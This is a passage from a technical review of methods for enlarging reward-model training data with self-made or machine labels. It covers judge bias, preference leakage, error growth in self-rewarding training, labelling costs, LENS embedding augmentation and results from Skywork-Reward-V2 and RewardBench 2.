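The last two rows probably show overcorrection. Before the extra training, the reward models chose lists about as often as people did, and sycophantic responses less often than people did. In the new pairs, the rejected response is always the one with the feature, so training on them lowers the reward model's scores for that feature, even where it was not overvalued. A developer should therefore compare the reward model's choices with people's before making such pairs. Adding the feature equally often to preferred and rejected responses would instead train the model to give it no weight, though Bharadwaj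 and colleagues did not report testing that design.

Another option is to correct the labeller before it labels anything. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) describes directions in the internal states of open-weight judges that correspond to position and length bias and that researchers can switch off.

### When the generator and the judge are related

A bias can also go unnoticed because the judge used for evaluation shares it. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied cases where the judge rating a trained model is related to the model that produced its training data. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, fine-tuned a separate student model on each set of answers, and used the same three models to judge the students.

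The leakage score measures how much two judges favour their own students. If a judge gives its own student a 60% win rate and the other judge gives that student 40%, the average is 50%, and the judge's own figure is 20% above it. The score averages this percentage across the two judges. For Mistral 7B students, it was 23.6% with GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% with Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% with GPT-4o and Llama. The last result may mean that GPT-4o and Llama have similar preferences, in which case replacing one with the other would not provide an independent check.

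Further tests with GPT-4o and Gemini showed that leakage depends on how closely the models are related:

| Data generator and judge | Average leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Generator fine-tuned on the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The score also rose with the share of synthetic data in the training mixture, with no clear threshold below which it was safe. The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers, but a small classifier could tell the three students apart 82.4% of the time, which suggests that each had picked up a recognisable style.

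These figures are for policies fine-tuned directly on a model's answers. Training on preference pairs caused much less leakage. The leakage score was 5.2% when GPT-4o and Gemini labelled pairs of the student's own responses and the researchers trained the student on those pairs with DPO. This is the closest case to augmentation, but Li and colleagues did not test a reward model. A reward model trained on GPT-4's labels could look better than it is when GPT-4 rates the responses it selects. Many of the policy results described earlier used UltraFeedback's GPT-4 labels and a GPT judge on AlpacaEval 2, so their absolute gains may be somewhat too high. Comparisons between methods that used the same labels should be less affected.

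Two remedies reduced the judge's bias. Rewriting the students' answers to neutralise their style reduced the leakage score from 17.5% to 9.0% for GPT and Gemini, and from 18.8% to 14.6% for Llama and Gemini. In another test, Li and colleagues used human labels to identify the judge's errors, then calculated how much more often those errors favoured a related model than an unrelated one. Calibrating the judge's scores on a separate set of examples reduced this difference from 17.8 to 7.3 points. When they instead told the judge to avoid the bias, the difference rose slightly to 18.3 points.

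### Why confident errors persist

In repeated self-training, a reward model that is confidently wrong receives almost no correction from its own labels. Suppose it scores the worse response in a pair 3 points higher. It then labels that response as preferred, and training on the label widens the gap slightly. The strength of this update is the probability the model assigns to the other response being preferred, about 0.05. A correct human label on the same pair would narrow the gap with a strength of 0.95, so it would outweigh about 20 of the model's own labels.

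The balance changes as the model learns. If a share $q$ of similar pairs have correct human labels and the rest have the wrong pseudo-label, training settles where the model gives the wrong response a probability of $1-q$ of being preferred. An even mixture of human and new pairs therefore leaves the model undecided, which is much better than confidently wrong. But this protection only works if the human pairs include similar cases. A small seed set may have no example of an unusual mistake, leaving no correct labels to counteract the wrong ones.

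Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, use disagreement between successive versions of a policy to limit overconfident labels. The policy samples five responses to each prompt and ranks them by implicit reward, and the previous version ranks the same five. If the two versions order 8 of the 10 possible pairs the same way, their consistency is 0.8. CREAM averages this over all prompts to get a single number $C$ for the round. It then trains on the best and worst responses with the loss

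$$C\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_w, y_l) + (1-C)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_l, y_w).$$

This is the same as giving every pair a soft label of $C$. The table shows the policies' average accuracy on five question-answering and mathematics benchmarks after two rounds.

| Labels | Llama 3 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (supervised fine-tuning only) | 80.2% | 49.4% |
| Self-labels, hard | 80.7% | 40.1% |
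| Self-labels, with a fixed soft label chosen by hand | 81.3% | 50.0% |
| CREAM | 83.4% | 50.5% |
| External reward model | 82.1% | 59.4% |

With hard labels, Llama 2 lost 9 points. A fixed soft label prevented this loss entirely, so the main benefit for that model came from softening the labels rather than measuring consistency. For Llama 3, measuring consistency added 2 points. The external reward model, which also used the benchmarks' correct answers, gave far better results for Llama 2. CREAM can prevent a weak labeller from doing harm, but it cannot make up for the labeller's inaccuracy.

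Successive versions of a model can also agree on a wrong label. By the last round, successive versions of the Llama 3 policy agreed on 92% of pairs. Wang and colleagues put overall ranking accuracy at no more than about 70%. If both figures applied to the same pairs, the two versions would be wrong together on at least 22% of them, and CREAM would treat those shared mistakes as reliable labels.

### How errors grow from round to round

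Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, measured how accurate a policy's judgements must be for self-rewarding to work. They call this accuracy self-reward fidelity. With yes-or-no rewards, it is the share of the policy's answers that the policy and GPT-5 judge the same way. In a safety task, they started from Llama 3.1 8B and changed some of its correct self-judgements to wrong ones before training. GPT-5 rated answer quality at 89.9% at the start.

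| Initial fidelity | Change in answer quality after three rounds |
|---|---|
| 84.8% (no added errors) | +2.3 points |
| 80.6% | +0.3 points |
| About 76% | −6.1 points |
| 72.1% | −13.3 points |
| 17.0% | −78.3 points |

At 72.1% fidelity, most labels are still right, so the earlier calculation implies slower progress rather than a decline. A control experiment by Zhu and colleagues helps explain the decline. After the same first update, one policy kept judging its own answers, while a frozen judge assessed the other's. By the third round, quality had fallen a further 12.8 points with self-judging but only 0.1 points with the frozen judge. The first update itself lowered quality by only about half a point, so nearly all the decline came from the policy becoming a worse judge as it trained on its own errors.

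Zhu and colleagues trace this to the weights that answering and judging share. Changes to the weights that improve answers can also improve judgements. But wrong labels can change the weights in a way that makes judgements worse, which produces more wrong labels. Their proof covers only a single training step, so it doesn't show how the errors develop over many rounds.

The choice of prompts can start the decline. In one attack, Zhu and colleagues prioritised prompts on which the model's judgements differed most from GPT-5's, and Llama 3.2 3B's answer quality fell from 88.6% to 39.9% in three rounds. A second attack used short prefixes designed to raise the model's self-assigned scores, and quality fell to 32.1%. But it also fell to 45.4% on ordinary prompts, so most of the decline did not require an attack. CREAM's quality also fell substantially under both attacks.

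Their remedy limits how much training a model to answer can change how it judges. Before each round, they take 16 question-answer pairs and calculate which directions of weight change would alter the model's verdicts on them. During training, they halve each update's component along those directions. On ordinary prompts, this raised the 3B model's final quality from 45.4% to 84.4%, still below its starting point. For three stronger models, it lowered final quality by only 0.2 to 0.3 points. Under attack, it improved self-rewarding by 2.9 to 34.5 points, depending on the model and the attack.

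A frozen judge is simpler than the new method and did nearly as well in one comparison. With Qwen 2.5 7B and the prompts on which it judged worst, final quality was 79.4% with the frozen judge and 81.7% with the new method.

These results all concern policies that judge their own answers. A separate reward model has its own weights, so training the policy does not change its scores. The feedback loop returns when the reward model relabels pairs and trains on them again, as in SER. A developer can break the loop by keeping the labels from an earlier version, or test each version on the same held-out human preference pairs to see whether accuracy falls.

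### Self-made rewards without preference pairs

In some reinforcement learning methods, a policy rewards its own answers directly, without preference pairs or a trained reward model. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) examines methods that reward an answer for agreeing with the policy's other answers to the same problem. Suppose 10 of 16 answers give the same wrong number, 4 are correct and 2 give another wrong number. If answers that match the majority get a reward of 1 and the others get 0, then 14 of the 16 rewards are wrong, an average error of 0.88. If each answer instead gets a reward equal to the share of the 16 answers that give the same number, the average error falls to 0.59.

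Tan and colleagues used an arithmetic task with known answers to vary three properties of the rewards separately. More errors slowed learning and eventually made training collapse. For the same amount of error, rewarding wrong answers too highly did more harm than rewarding correct answers too little. Tying the rewards closely to the policy's confidence helped when the policy's most common answer was right and hurt when that answer was wrong. In ordinary self-rewarding runs, errors accumulated and increasingly took the form of excessive rewards for wrong answers.

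Their remedy trains two policies and pools their answers, so that one policy's confident mistake has less influence. It switches between majority and vote-share rewards depending on the policies' joint confidence, and trains on fewer of the majority's answers when that confidence is low. The researchers merge the two policies into one at the end. The next table shows Qwen2.5-Math-7B's averages over six mathematics benchmarks, first for a single attempt and then for the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts.

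| Rewards | One attempt | Eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 25.7% | 54.8% |
| Language model as judge | 13.4% | 22.5% |
| Majority vote of one policy | 33.0% | 47.1% |
| Best earlier method (Co-rewarding) | 35.3% | 51.2% |
| Two policies | 37.5% | 52.8% |
| Correct answers | 38.9% | 55.5% |

With one attempt per problem, the two-policy method did almost as well as training with correct answers. With eight attempts, every self-rewarding method did worse than the original model. These methods seem to have made the policy more consistent on problems it could already sometimes solve, but caused it to lose some rarer correct solutions.

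The finding about excessive rewards applies only partly to preference pairs. A pair records which response is better, so overrating a bad response matters only if it then scores above the better one, and overrating both equally has no effect. The danger of confident mistakes applies more directly, because best-worst selection also favours responses that the labeller scores extremely highly. A second labeller could help there in the same way as the second policy, if it does not share the first one's mistakes.

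In *Group-Marginalized Self-Rewarding RL Drives Zero-Label Self-Evolving*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) deal with the random part of such errors. They kept one correct and one incorrect answer fixed and drew 100 different sets of accompanying answers. The same answer received a high reward with some sets and a low one with others, because the majority answer changed. Their method averages an answer's reward over many such sets. This evens out the differences between sets, but if most sets have the same wrong majority, the average will still favour the wrong answer.

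## What the methods cost and how they compare

Most remedies for bad labels take extra computation, whether to judge the responses again with their order swapped, average several scores, or sample a larger pool of responses to choose from. How much of this a developer can do depends on how the computation grows with N, the number of responses sampled for each prompt.

A language model can read a whole text in one pass but needs a separate pass for every token it writes, so reading costs less than writing. Huang and colleagues give GPT-4o's 2024 price as $2.50 per million tokens read and $10 per million written.

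| Labeller | Calls per prompt | N = 8 | N = 64 | Text written per call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge compares every pair | N(N − 1)/2 | 28 | 2,016 | A verdict |
| Judge runs a knockout tournament | 3N/2 − 2 | 10 | 94 | A verdict |
| Judge scores each response | N | 8 | 64 | A verdict |
| Probability of "Yes" | N | 8 | 64 | One token |
| Reward model | N | 8 | 64 | None |
| Implicit reward | N | 8 | 64 | None |
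| Log-probability | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |

With 64 responses, the tournament takes 94 matches, with 32 in the opening round, 31 among the winners and 31 among the losers. Showing each pair in both orders doubles the number of comparisons, and scoring each response three times, as Yuan and colleagues did, triples the number of scores. The log-probability takes no extra computation because the policy already computes it when sampling. One of the implicit reward's two log-probabilities also comes from sampling, and the other requires a pass through the reference model.

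### A budget for 10,000 pairs

A developer who wants 10,000 new pairs might sample eight responses to each of 10,000 prompts. This estimate assumes 100 tokens per prompt, 300 per response, 200 for the judge's instructions and 150 for a written verdict. Sampling produces 24 million tokens, whichever labelling method is used. At an assumed 2,000 tokens a second, an 8-billion-parameter model takes 3.3 hours to generate them. Huang and colleagues cite $32.77 an hour for a cloud machine with eight A100 chips, or $4.10 per chip, so sampling on one chip costs about $14.

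| Labeller | Tokens read (millions) | Tokens written (millions) | Cost of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, every pair in both orders | 504 | 84 | $2,100 |
| Judge, tournament in both orders | 180 | 30 | $750 |
| Judge, one score per response | 48 | 12 | $240 |
| Probability of "Yes" (50-token question) | 36 | 0.08 | $6 |
| Reward model | 32 | 0 | $5 |
| Log-probability | 0 | 0 | $0 |
| People, one label per pair | – | – | $6,700 |

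The judge's costs are based on the GPT-4o prices above. The costs for the reward model and the "Yes" probability are based on Huang and colleagues' estimate of $0.00013 to run a reward model over one example, which I take to mean one pair of responses.

Lee and colleagues calculated in 2023 that a human label costs $0.67, based on Google Cloud's rate of about $0.11 per 50 words and an average of 304 words to read. This excludes the cost of training labellers and any premium for experts. Other estimates vary with the task. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that its own labels cost $0.10 to $0.70 per pair and take between 10 seconds and 5 minutes each. *Balancing the Budget* (2025) cites $0.50 to $1.00 for a human label and $0.001 to $0.01 for one from a language model. For short TikTok comments, which need one label each and no comparison, *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports $0.083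 per human label and $0.001 per label from GPT-5.2.

Some published savings depend heavily on how the researchers count costs. *HRLAIF* reports a cost of ¥6.3 for a pair labelled by three people, and ¥0.32 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to label nine responses to a prompt, which can form 36 pairs. Huang and colleagues say SER costs $0.10 per pair, less than a sixth of the cost of human labelling. But nearly all of this pays for the 15% of pairs that people label, and the three rounds of self-labelling add only $0.0004. The saving comes almost entirely from having people label only 15% of the pairs, regardless of how good the other labels are.

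A cheap labeller can be worth using even if it makes many mistakes, provided they are random. Scoring each response once costs $0.024 per pair, so 28 machine-labelled pairs cost the same as one human label. By the earlier calculation for random label swaps, 28 times as many pairs can make up for an error rate of about 40%. Extra pairs can't make up for a labeller that consistently picks longer responses. Small reward models and "Yes" probabilities both cost so little to use that the choice between them should depend only on accuracy.

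### Three kinds of self-made labels in one test

Tao and colleagues compared self-rewarding, self-evolved and likelihood labels in one experiment, evaluating reward models rather than policies. They started with 1,000 human-labelled pairs from HH-RLHF or TL;DR and used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the base model. To create extra pairs, they had the base model write several responses to each training prompt, then used each method to choose the winners. They evaluated each reward model by having it pick the best of 16 responses and averaging the scores that a Skywork gold reward model gave its picks.

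The table gives those averages for twofold, fourfold and eightfold augmentation. The first three columns of scores are for self-made labels, and the next two are for labels from a separate, well-trained reward model. LENS, Tao and colleagues' own method, creates no text.

| Training data | Self-rewarding | Self-evolved | Likelihood | Separate reward model, all weights trained | Separate reward model, small network on frozen Llama | LENS |
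|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, seed only | 1.49 | 1.49 | 1.49 | 1.49 | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| HH-RLHF, 2× | 1.48 | 1.42 | 1.37 | 1.57 | 1.51 | 1.86 |
| HH-RLHF, 4× | 1.59 | 1.54 | 1.25 | 1.78 | 1.62 | 1.94 |
| HH-RLHF, 8× | 1.77 | 1.63 | 1.32 | 1.93 | 1.73 | 2.20 |
| TL;DR, seed only | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| TL;DR, 2× | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 1.25 |
| TL;DR, 4× | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.97 | 1.02 | 1.44 |
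| TL;DR, 8× | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 1.23 | 1.11 | 1.48 |

Self-rewarding did best of the three self-made methods on both datasets. At eightfold augmentation, it gained 0.28 on HH-RLHF and 0.26 on TL;DR, which is 64% and 48% of what the separate reward model's labels added when all weights were trained. Self-evolved labels gained 0.14 and 0.06. Likelihood labels made the reward model worse at every size.

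These gains are modest. If the gold model's scores follow the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 0.28 between two responses means people would prefer the higher-scoring one 57% of the time. On HH-RLHF, twofold augmentation, which adds 1,000 pairs, did not help with any of the three methods.

### How far to trust the ranking

Tao and colleagues report the spread over three runs only for LENS, where it ranges from 0.03 to 0.12. If the other methods vary as much, self-rewarding's gains at eightfold augmentation are probably real, but the self-evolved method's gain of 0.06 on TL;DR could easily be chance. The likelihood method's losses on TL;DR are also small, but all six of its scores are below the corresponding seed-only scores. Together, the six scores are stronger evidence of a loss than any one alone, although they are not fully independent comparisons because each group of three shares the same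 seed-only result.

The order of the methods may also reflect how much relevant training each labeller had. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had been through extensive instruction tuning before the experiment, and prompting it as a judge draws directly on that training. The self-evolved reward model started from the same Llama, but it had only 1,000 pairs from which to learn which responses should score higher. With 50,000 seed pairs, the order might be different. The test may also have covered only SER's basic idea, since the brief description of the self-evolved baseline includes ranking responses by reward but does not mention SER's confidence filters or repeated rounds.

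It is unclear which method Tao and colleagues used as their likelihood baseline. They describe it as using the likelihood of the responses to decide the preference, but they cite Garg and colleagues, who use the probability of the word "Yes". If the baseline used the log-probability of the response itself, its poor result is unsurprising and is not evidence about "Yes" labels. If it used the probability of "Yes", the result conflicts with Garg and colleagues' comparison, in which policies trained on "Yes" labels did better than policies trained on five-point scores. That conflict could arise because Garg and colleagues trained policies, while Tao and colleagues trained reward models.

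The separate reward model had a large advantage as a labeller because Tao and colleagues trained it on the complete HH-RLHF and TL;DR training sets, which they put at over 100,000 examples each. At $0.67 per label, each set would cost at least $67,000 to label, yet the experiment was meant to represent a developer with 1,000 labels. Its score of 1.93 on HH-RLHF shows how useful new text can be when it is labelled well, but a developer with only the seed data could not reproduce that result.

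One gold model also scores every result, so any bias it shares with a labeller favours that labeller. The results don't include the gold score of a response picked at random from the 16, so readers can't tell whether a reward model trained on likelihood labels still beats random selection. They also leave out the score when the gold model picks the response, so it is unclear how much room for improvement remains above 2.20.

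Some numbers for LENS differ between the text and the main table. On HH-RLHF, the text gives 1.96 for fourfold augmentation and 2.17 for eightfold, while the table gives 1.94 and 2.20. On TL;DR, the text gives 1.42 and 1.46, while the table gives 1.44 and 1.48. These differences are too small to change the ranking of the methods.

### Sampling temperature

New pairs are useful only if the two responses differ, and the sampling temperature controls how much they do. The model divides its raw token scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities. If two tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20% at a temperature of 1, the first rises to 91% at 0.6 and falls to 76% at 1.2. A low temperature therefore produces similar responses that are hard to rank, while a high one produces more variety but also more mistakes.

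Tao and colleagues tried three temperatures on HH-RLHF, with fourfold augmentation and labels from the separate reward model. The gold score was 1.72 at temperature 0.6, 1.78 at 1.0 and 1.63 at 1.2. The difference between 0.6 and 1.0 is within ordinary variation between runs, so the test mainly suggests avoiding 1.2. A weaker labeller might have a different best temperature, because higher temperatures produce more varied responses. This would make pairs easier to rank, but would also produce more unusual responses, for which the labeller's scores might be badly wrong.

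### LENS: new pairs without new text

LENS (Latent EmbeddiNg for Synthesis) works on embeddings, the lists of 4,096 numbers that Llama produces internally after reading a prompt and response. A small network called a variational autoencoder learns to compress each embedding to 16 numbers and rebuild the original from them. An extra term in its training loss pushes the compressed versions of preferred and rejected responses apart.

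The method makes a new example by adding a little random noise to the 16 numbers and rebuilding an embedding from the result. It keeps only the candidates that are most plausible according to the autoencoder. Each new example keeps the label, preferred or rejected, of the response it came from, so the method needs no labeller. The reward model is a second small network that takes embeddings as input and trains on the original and new pairs together.

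The fairest comparison for LENS is the same small network trained on text labelled by the separate reward model. At eightfold augmentation, LENS scored 2.20 on HH-RLHF and 1.48 on TL;DR, while this baseline scored 1.73 and 1.11. Adding noise directly to the embeddings, without the autoencoder, gave 1.46 and 0.79. In a related test, Tao and colleagues used each of two reward models to choose training examples for a policy. GPT-4 preferred the policy trained on the examples chosen with the LENS model 61% of the time.

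LENS copies its labels from the human pairs, so it adds no information about preferences. It probably helps by preventing the small network from memorising 1,000 pairs in a space of 4,096 dimensions. The result depends on the autoencoder's design. On HH-RLHF with fourfold augmentation, the score was 1.96 when the autoencoder used separate final layers to encode preferred and rejected responses. It fell to 1.47 when both kinds shared every layer, close to the 1.43 from seed data alone. Tao and colleagues tuned several other LENS settings using the same gold score, but they seem to have tested only the temperature for the text methods, which may have widened the gap between the two approaches.

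Their theory does not explain the gain either. With $n$ seed pairs and augmentation by a factor of $k$, and with the constants they estimated from their own experiments, the upper limit on the reward model's error is

$$\frac{15.4}{\sqrt{kn}} + \frac{k-1}{k}\cdot 5.63\,n^{-0.26}.$$

More synthetic pairs reduce the first term, the sampling error. The second term is the bias from imperfect copies, which shrinks more slowly than the sampling error as $n$ grows. Augmentation therefore improves the upper limit only when $n$ is below about 66. Tao and colleagues conclude that it can do so once $n$ exceeds about 66, because their proof reverses an inequality. For 1,000 seed pairs, eightfold augmentation raises the limit from 0.49 to 0.99, which makes it worse. The reward model can still improve when the limit worsens, and the measured gains held from 100 to 50,000 seed pairs, but the theorem doesn't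 support those gains.

LENS is faster than generating text, but it saves little money. For eightfold augmentation on HH-RLHF, the text method took 3.6 hours on one A100 for generation and 5.2 hours in total, while LENS took 0.2 hours for generation and 0.4 in total. At $4.10 an hour, the totals come to about $21 for the text method and $2 for LENS, while the 1,000 seed labels would cost $670. LENS's generator has 0.5 million parameters, compared with 8 billion for the text method, but LENS still has to run the full Llama to embed every response it trains on or scores. It also can't provide training examples of anything the policy has started to write since the seed data were collected.

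### Tens of millions of pairs

*Skywork-Reward-V2* tests the effect of a very large supply of preference pairs. It starts with 40 million pairs from public datasets, most of them containing text written by language models, and keeps 26 million after curation. It then uses these to train eight reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

The first stage combined human and machine work over eight rounds. Each round identified human-checked pairs that the current reward model got wrong, then retrieved similar pairs from the unchecked pool. A group of language models, given up to eight comparable human-labelled examples, labelled the new pairs. The second stage used the filters described earlier to extend the curation to tens of millions of pairs without further human work.

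An experiment on an early version of the data shows how much the human labels contributed. The researchers trained reward models on the accumulated pairs after each round and averaged their benchmark scores. "Flipped" means they also added the discarded pairs to the training data with their labels reversed.

| Curation | Before the first round | After eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.0 | 72.2 |
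| Machines only | 71.0 | 74.2 |
| Machines only, plus flipped pairs | 70.5 | 74.5 |
| People and machines | 71.0 | 79.0 |
| People and machines, plus flipped pairs | 73.0 | 83.0 |

Without curation, eight rounds of extra data added 2.2 points, and another 12 million uncurated pairs in the second stage did not improve on the starting model. With flipped pairs included, human-guided curation raised the final score by 10.8 points over no curation, while machine curation alone raised it by 2.3 points, about a fifth as much. Self-made labels can account for only part of those 2.3 points, because the machine curation also used outside language models much larger than the reward model.

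Flipping labels added 4 points with human guidance and 0.3 without it. A developer who flips a label has to be confident that the original is wrong. In a separate check, people agreed with 92% of the flips made by the two human-guided reward models, but with 60% of those made by two older Skywork models working together.

Human labelling improved the starting model more when labellers had more information and tools. In a smaller experiment, labellers who saw only the conversation and the two responses improved the model by 0.4 points, which could be chance. Those who also had a language model's notes on what a good answer should contain improved it by 1.1 points. The full procedure, which let labellers use search engines and leading language models, improved it by 3.2 points. People made the final judgements, but some of the gain credited to them came from outside models. Without human examples,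 language models agreed with the final human-checked labels on 75% of objective pairs and 63% of subjective ones. With human guidance and retrieved examples, agreement rose to 93% and 84%. Those examples came from the same human-checked set, which may have inflated the last two figures somewhat.

The team produced few human labels relative to the size of the dataset. It produced 2,000 to 3,000 a week for about nine months, which suggests a total of roughly 80,000 to 120,000. At $0.10 to $0.70 each, these would cost $8,000 to $84,000.

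The researchers also suggest how to spend a budget of $50,000, assuming $0.50 per human label, $0.05 per human-guided machine label and $0.01 per automatically curated pair. Their example includes 50,000 human labels, 500,000 guided machine labels and several million automatically curated pairs. The human and guided labels alone would cost $50,000, leaving nothing for automatic curation. Halving the number of guided labels would free $12,500, enough to curate 1.25 million pairs. That is still more than the 290,000 curated pairs with which an 8-billion-parameter model outperformed the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

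A single judge combining all the language models used for labelling averaged 86.0% over seven benchmarks. The 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on the 26 million pairs averaged 85.7%, and a version that added flipped pairs averaged 88.6%. The version with flipped pairs scored higher than the combined judge on five benchmarks, most of which depend more on human taste or on not being swayed by superficial style. The judge scored higher on the other two, which test whether answers are correct. Human labels may explain this pattern by supplying something the judges lacked, though filtering out inconsistent labels could also have helped.

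### What RewardBench 2 adds

RewardBench 2 gives a partly independent check on these results. Malik and colleagues built it from 1,865 prompts in six areas, and most of the prompts are unpublished questions from real users. For precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u", a program checks which response complies. People verified every mathematics item. The factual questions rely more on language models, two of which had to agree on whether a response was accurate.

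In Malik and colleagues' 2025 comparison, the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model came first with 84.1%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as a judge, scored 79.5%, and the best conventional reward model with 70 billion parameters scored 76.5%. On precise instructions, Skywork scored 66.3% and the larger reward model 41.9%. Good data can evidently make up for a large difference in size. The larger reward model did better, with 86.2% against Skywork's 81.2%, on questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, where a reward model should not strongly prefer one correct answer over another.

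Malik and colleagues also trained their own reward models on two public collections of pairs. For every base model they tried, training on both collections gave a better average score than training on either alone. In mathematics, however, the choice of base model mattered most. Reward models built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 did better than those built on 70-billion-parameter Llama models, so more pairs may do little for a skill that the base model lacks. Eight of their 18 best reward models were trained on two passes through the data instead of the usual one, which makes it more plausible that extra training alone explains some of SER's gain.

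A high score on RewardBench 2 did not guarantee a better policy in Malik and colleagues' PPO experiments, but the Skywork researchers trained clearly better policies with their new reward model than with an older one. They started from a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B that averaged 33.2 on four chat benchmarks. Reinforcement learning with the older 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model lowered the average to 31.6, while the new model of the same size raised it to 40.9. With Qwen2.5-7B, the average rose from 40.0 to 45.9 with the older reward model and to 52.3 with the new one. The two teams used different prompts and benchmarks, which may explain the disagreement.

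### Where newer reward models get their labels

Several reward models from 2026 use little or no new human labelling, but their information about preferences still comes mostly from people, stronger models or rules that people wrote. *C2* (2026) describes a reward model that writes its own rubrics, or lists of criteria, before judging. With Qwen3-8B, it averaged 78.5% over four benchmarks, the same as when it used rubrics from Qwen3-32B, a model four times as large. But its training started from 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs, whose preferences came from GPT-4.

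*WildReward* (2026) trains reward models on feedback that users give in ordinary conversations with a chatbot. These models matched or exceeded conventional ones without any annotated preference pairs. The method avoids the cost of labelling but still relies on human judgements.

For models that handle images as well as text, *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) makes pairs by altering captions found on the web and treating the original as the preferred caption. A small scoring layer learned more from these pairs than from an equal number from RLAIF-V, a curated dataset. A rule sets the labels, as in RLCD and in Wang and colleagues' mismatched answers, so they don't depend on the reward model's own judgments.

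*High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) sets up a more direct comparison between human and machine labels. Its researchers took 155,577 human-labelled pairs from Chatbot Arena and had Gemini, acting as a judge, relabel them. They then built mixtures, one with 45,000 human and 110,000 machine labels and another with 77,000 of each, to study how much weight each training example should get. The prompts and responses stay the same, so any difference between reward models must come from the labels or chance. Here too, the machine labels come from a strong outside model.

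*CMI-RewardBench* (2026), a paper on music reward models, gives a rough idea of how many pseudo-labels a developer might need. The researchers pretrained a reward model on sets of 4,000 to 110,000 pseudo-labelled examples. Training directly on 3,500 human-labelled examples gave 72.2% accuracy on the human test set. Larger pseudo-labelled sets generally did better after the same number of passes through the data, and the researchers recommend at least ten times as many pseudo-labels as human labels. Larger sets also mean more training steps, so part of the benefit may again come from longer training. By this rule, a developer would need at least 10,000 new pairs for the 1,000 seed pairs in Tao and colleagues' test, where self-rewarding was still improving at the largest size they tried.
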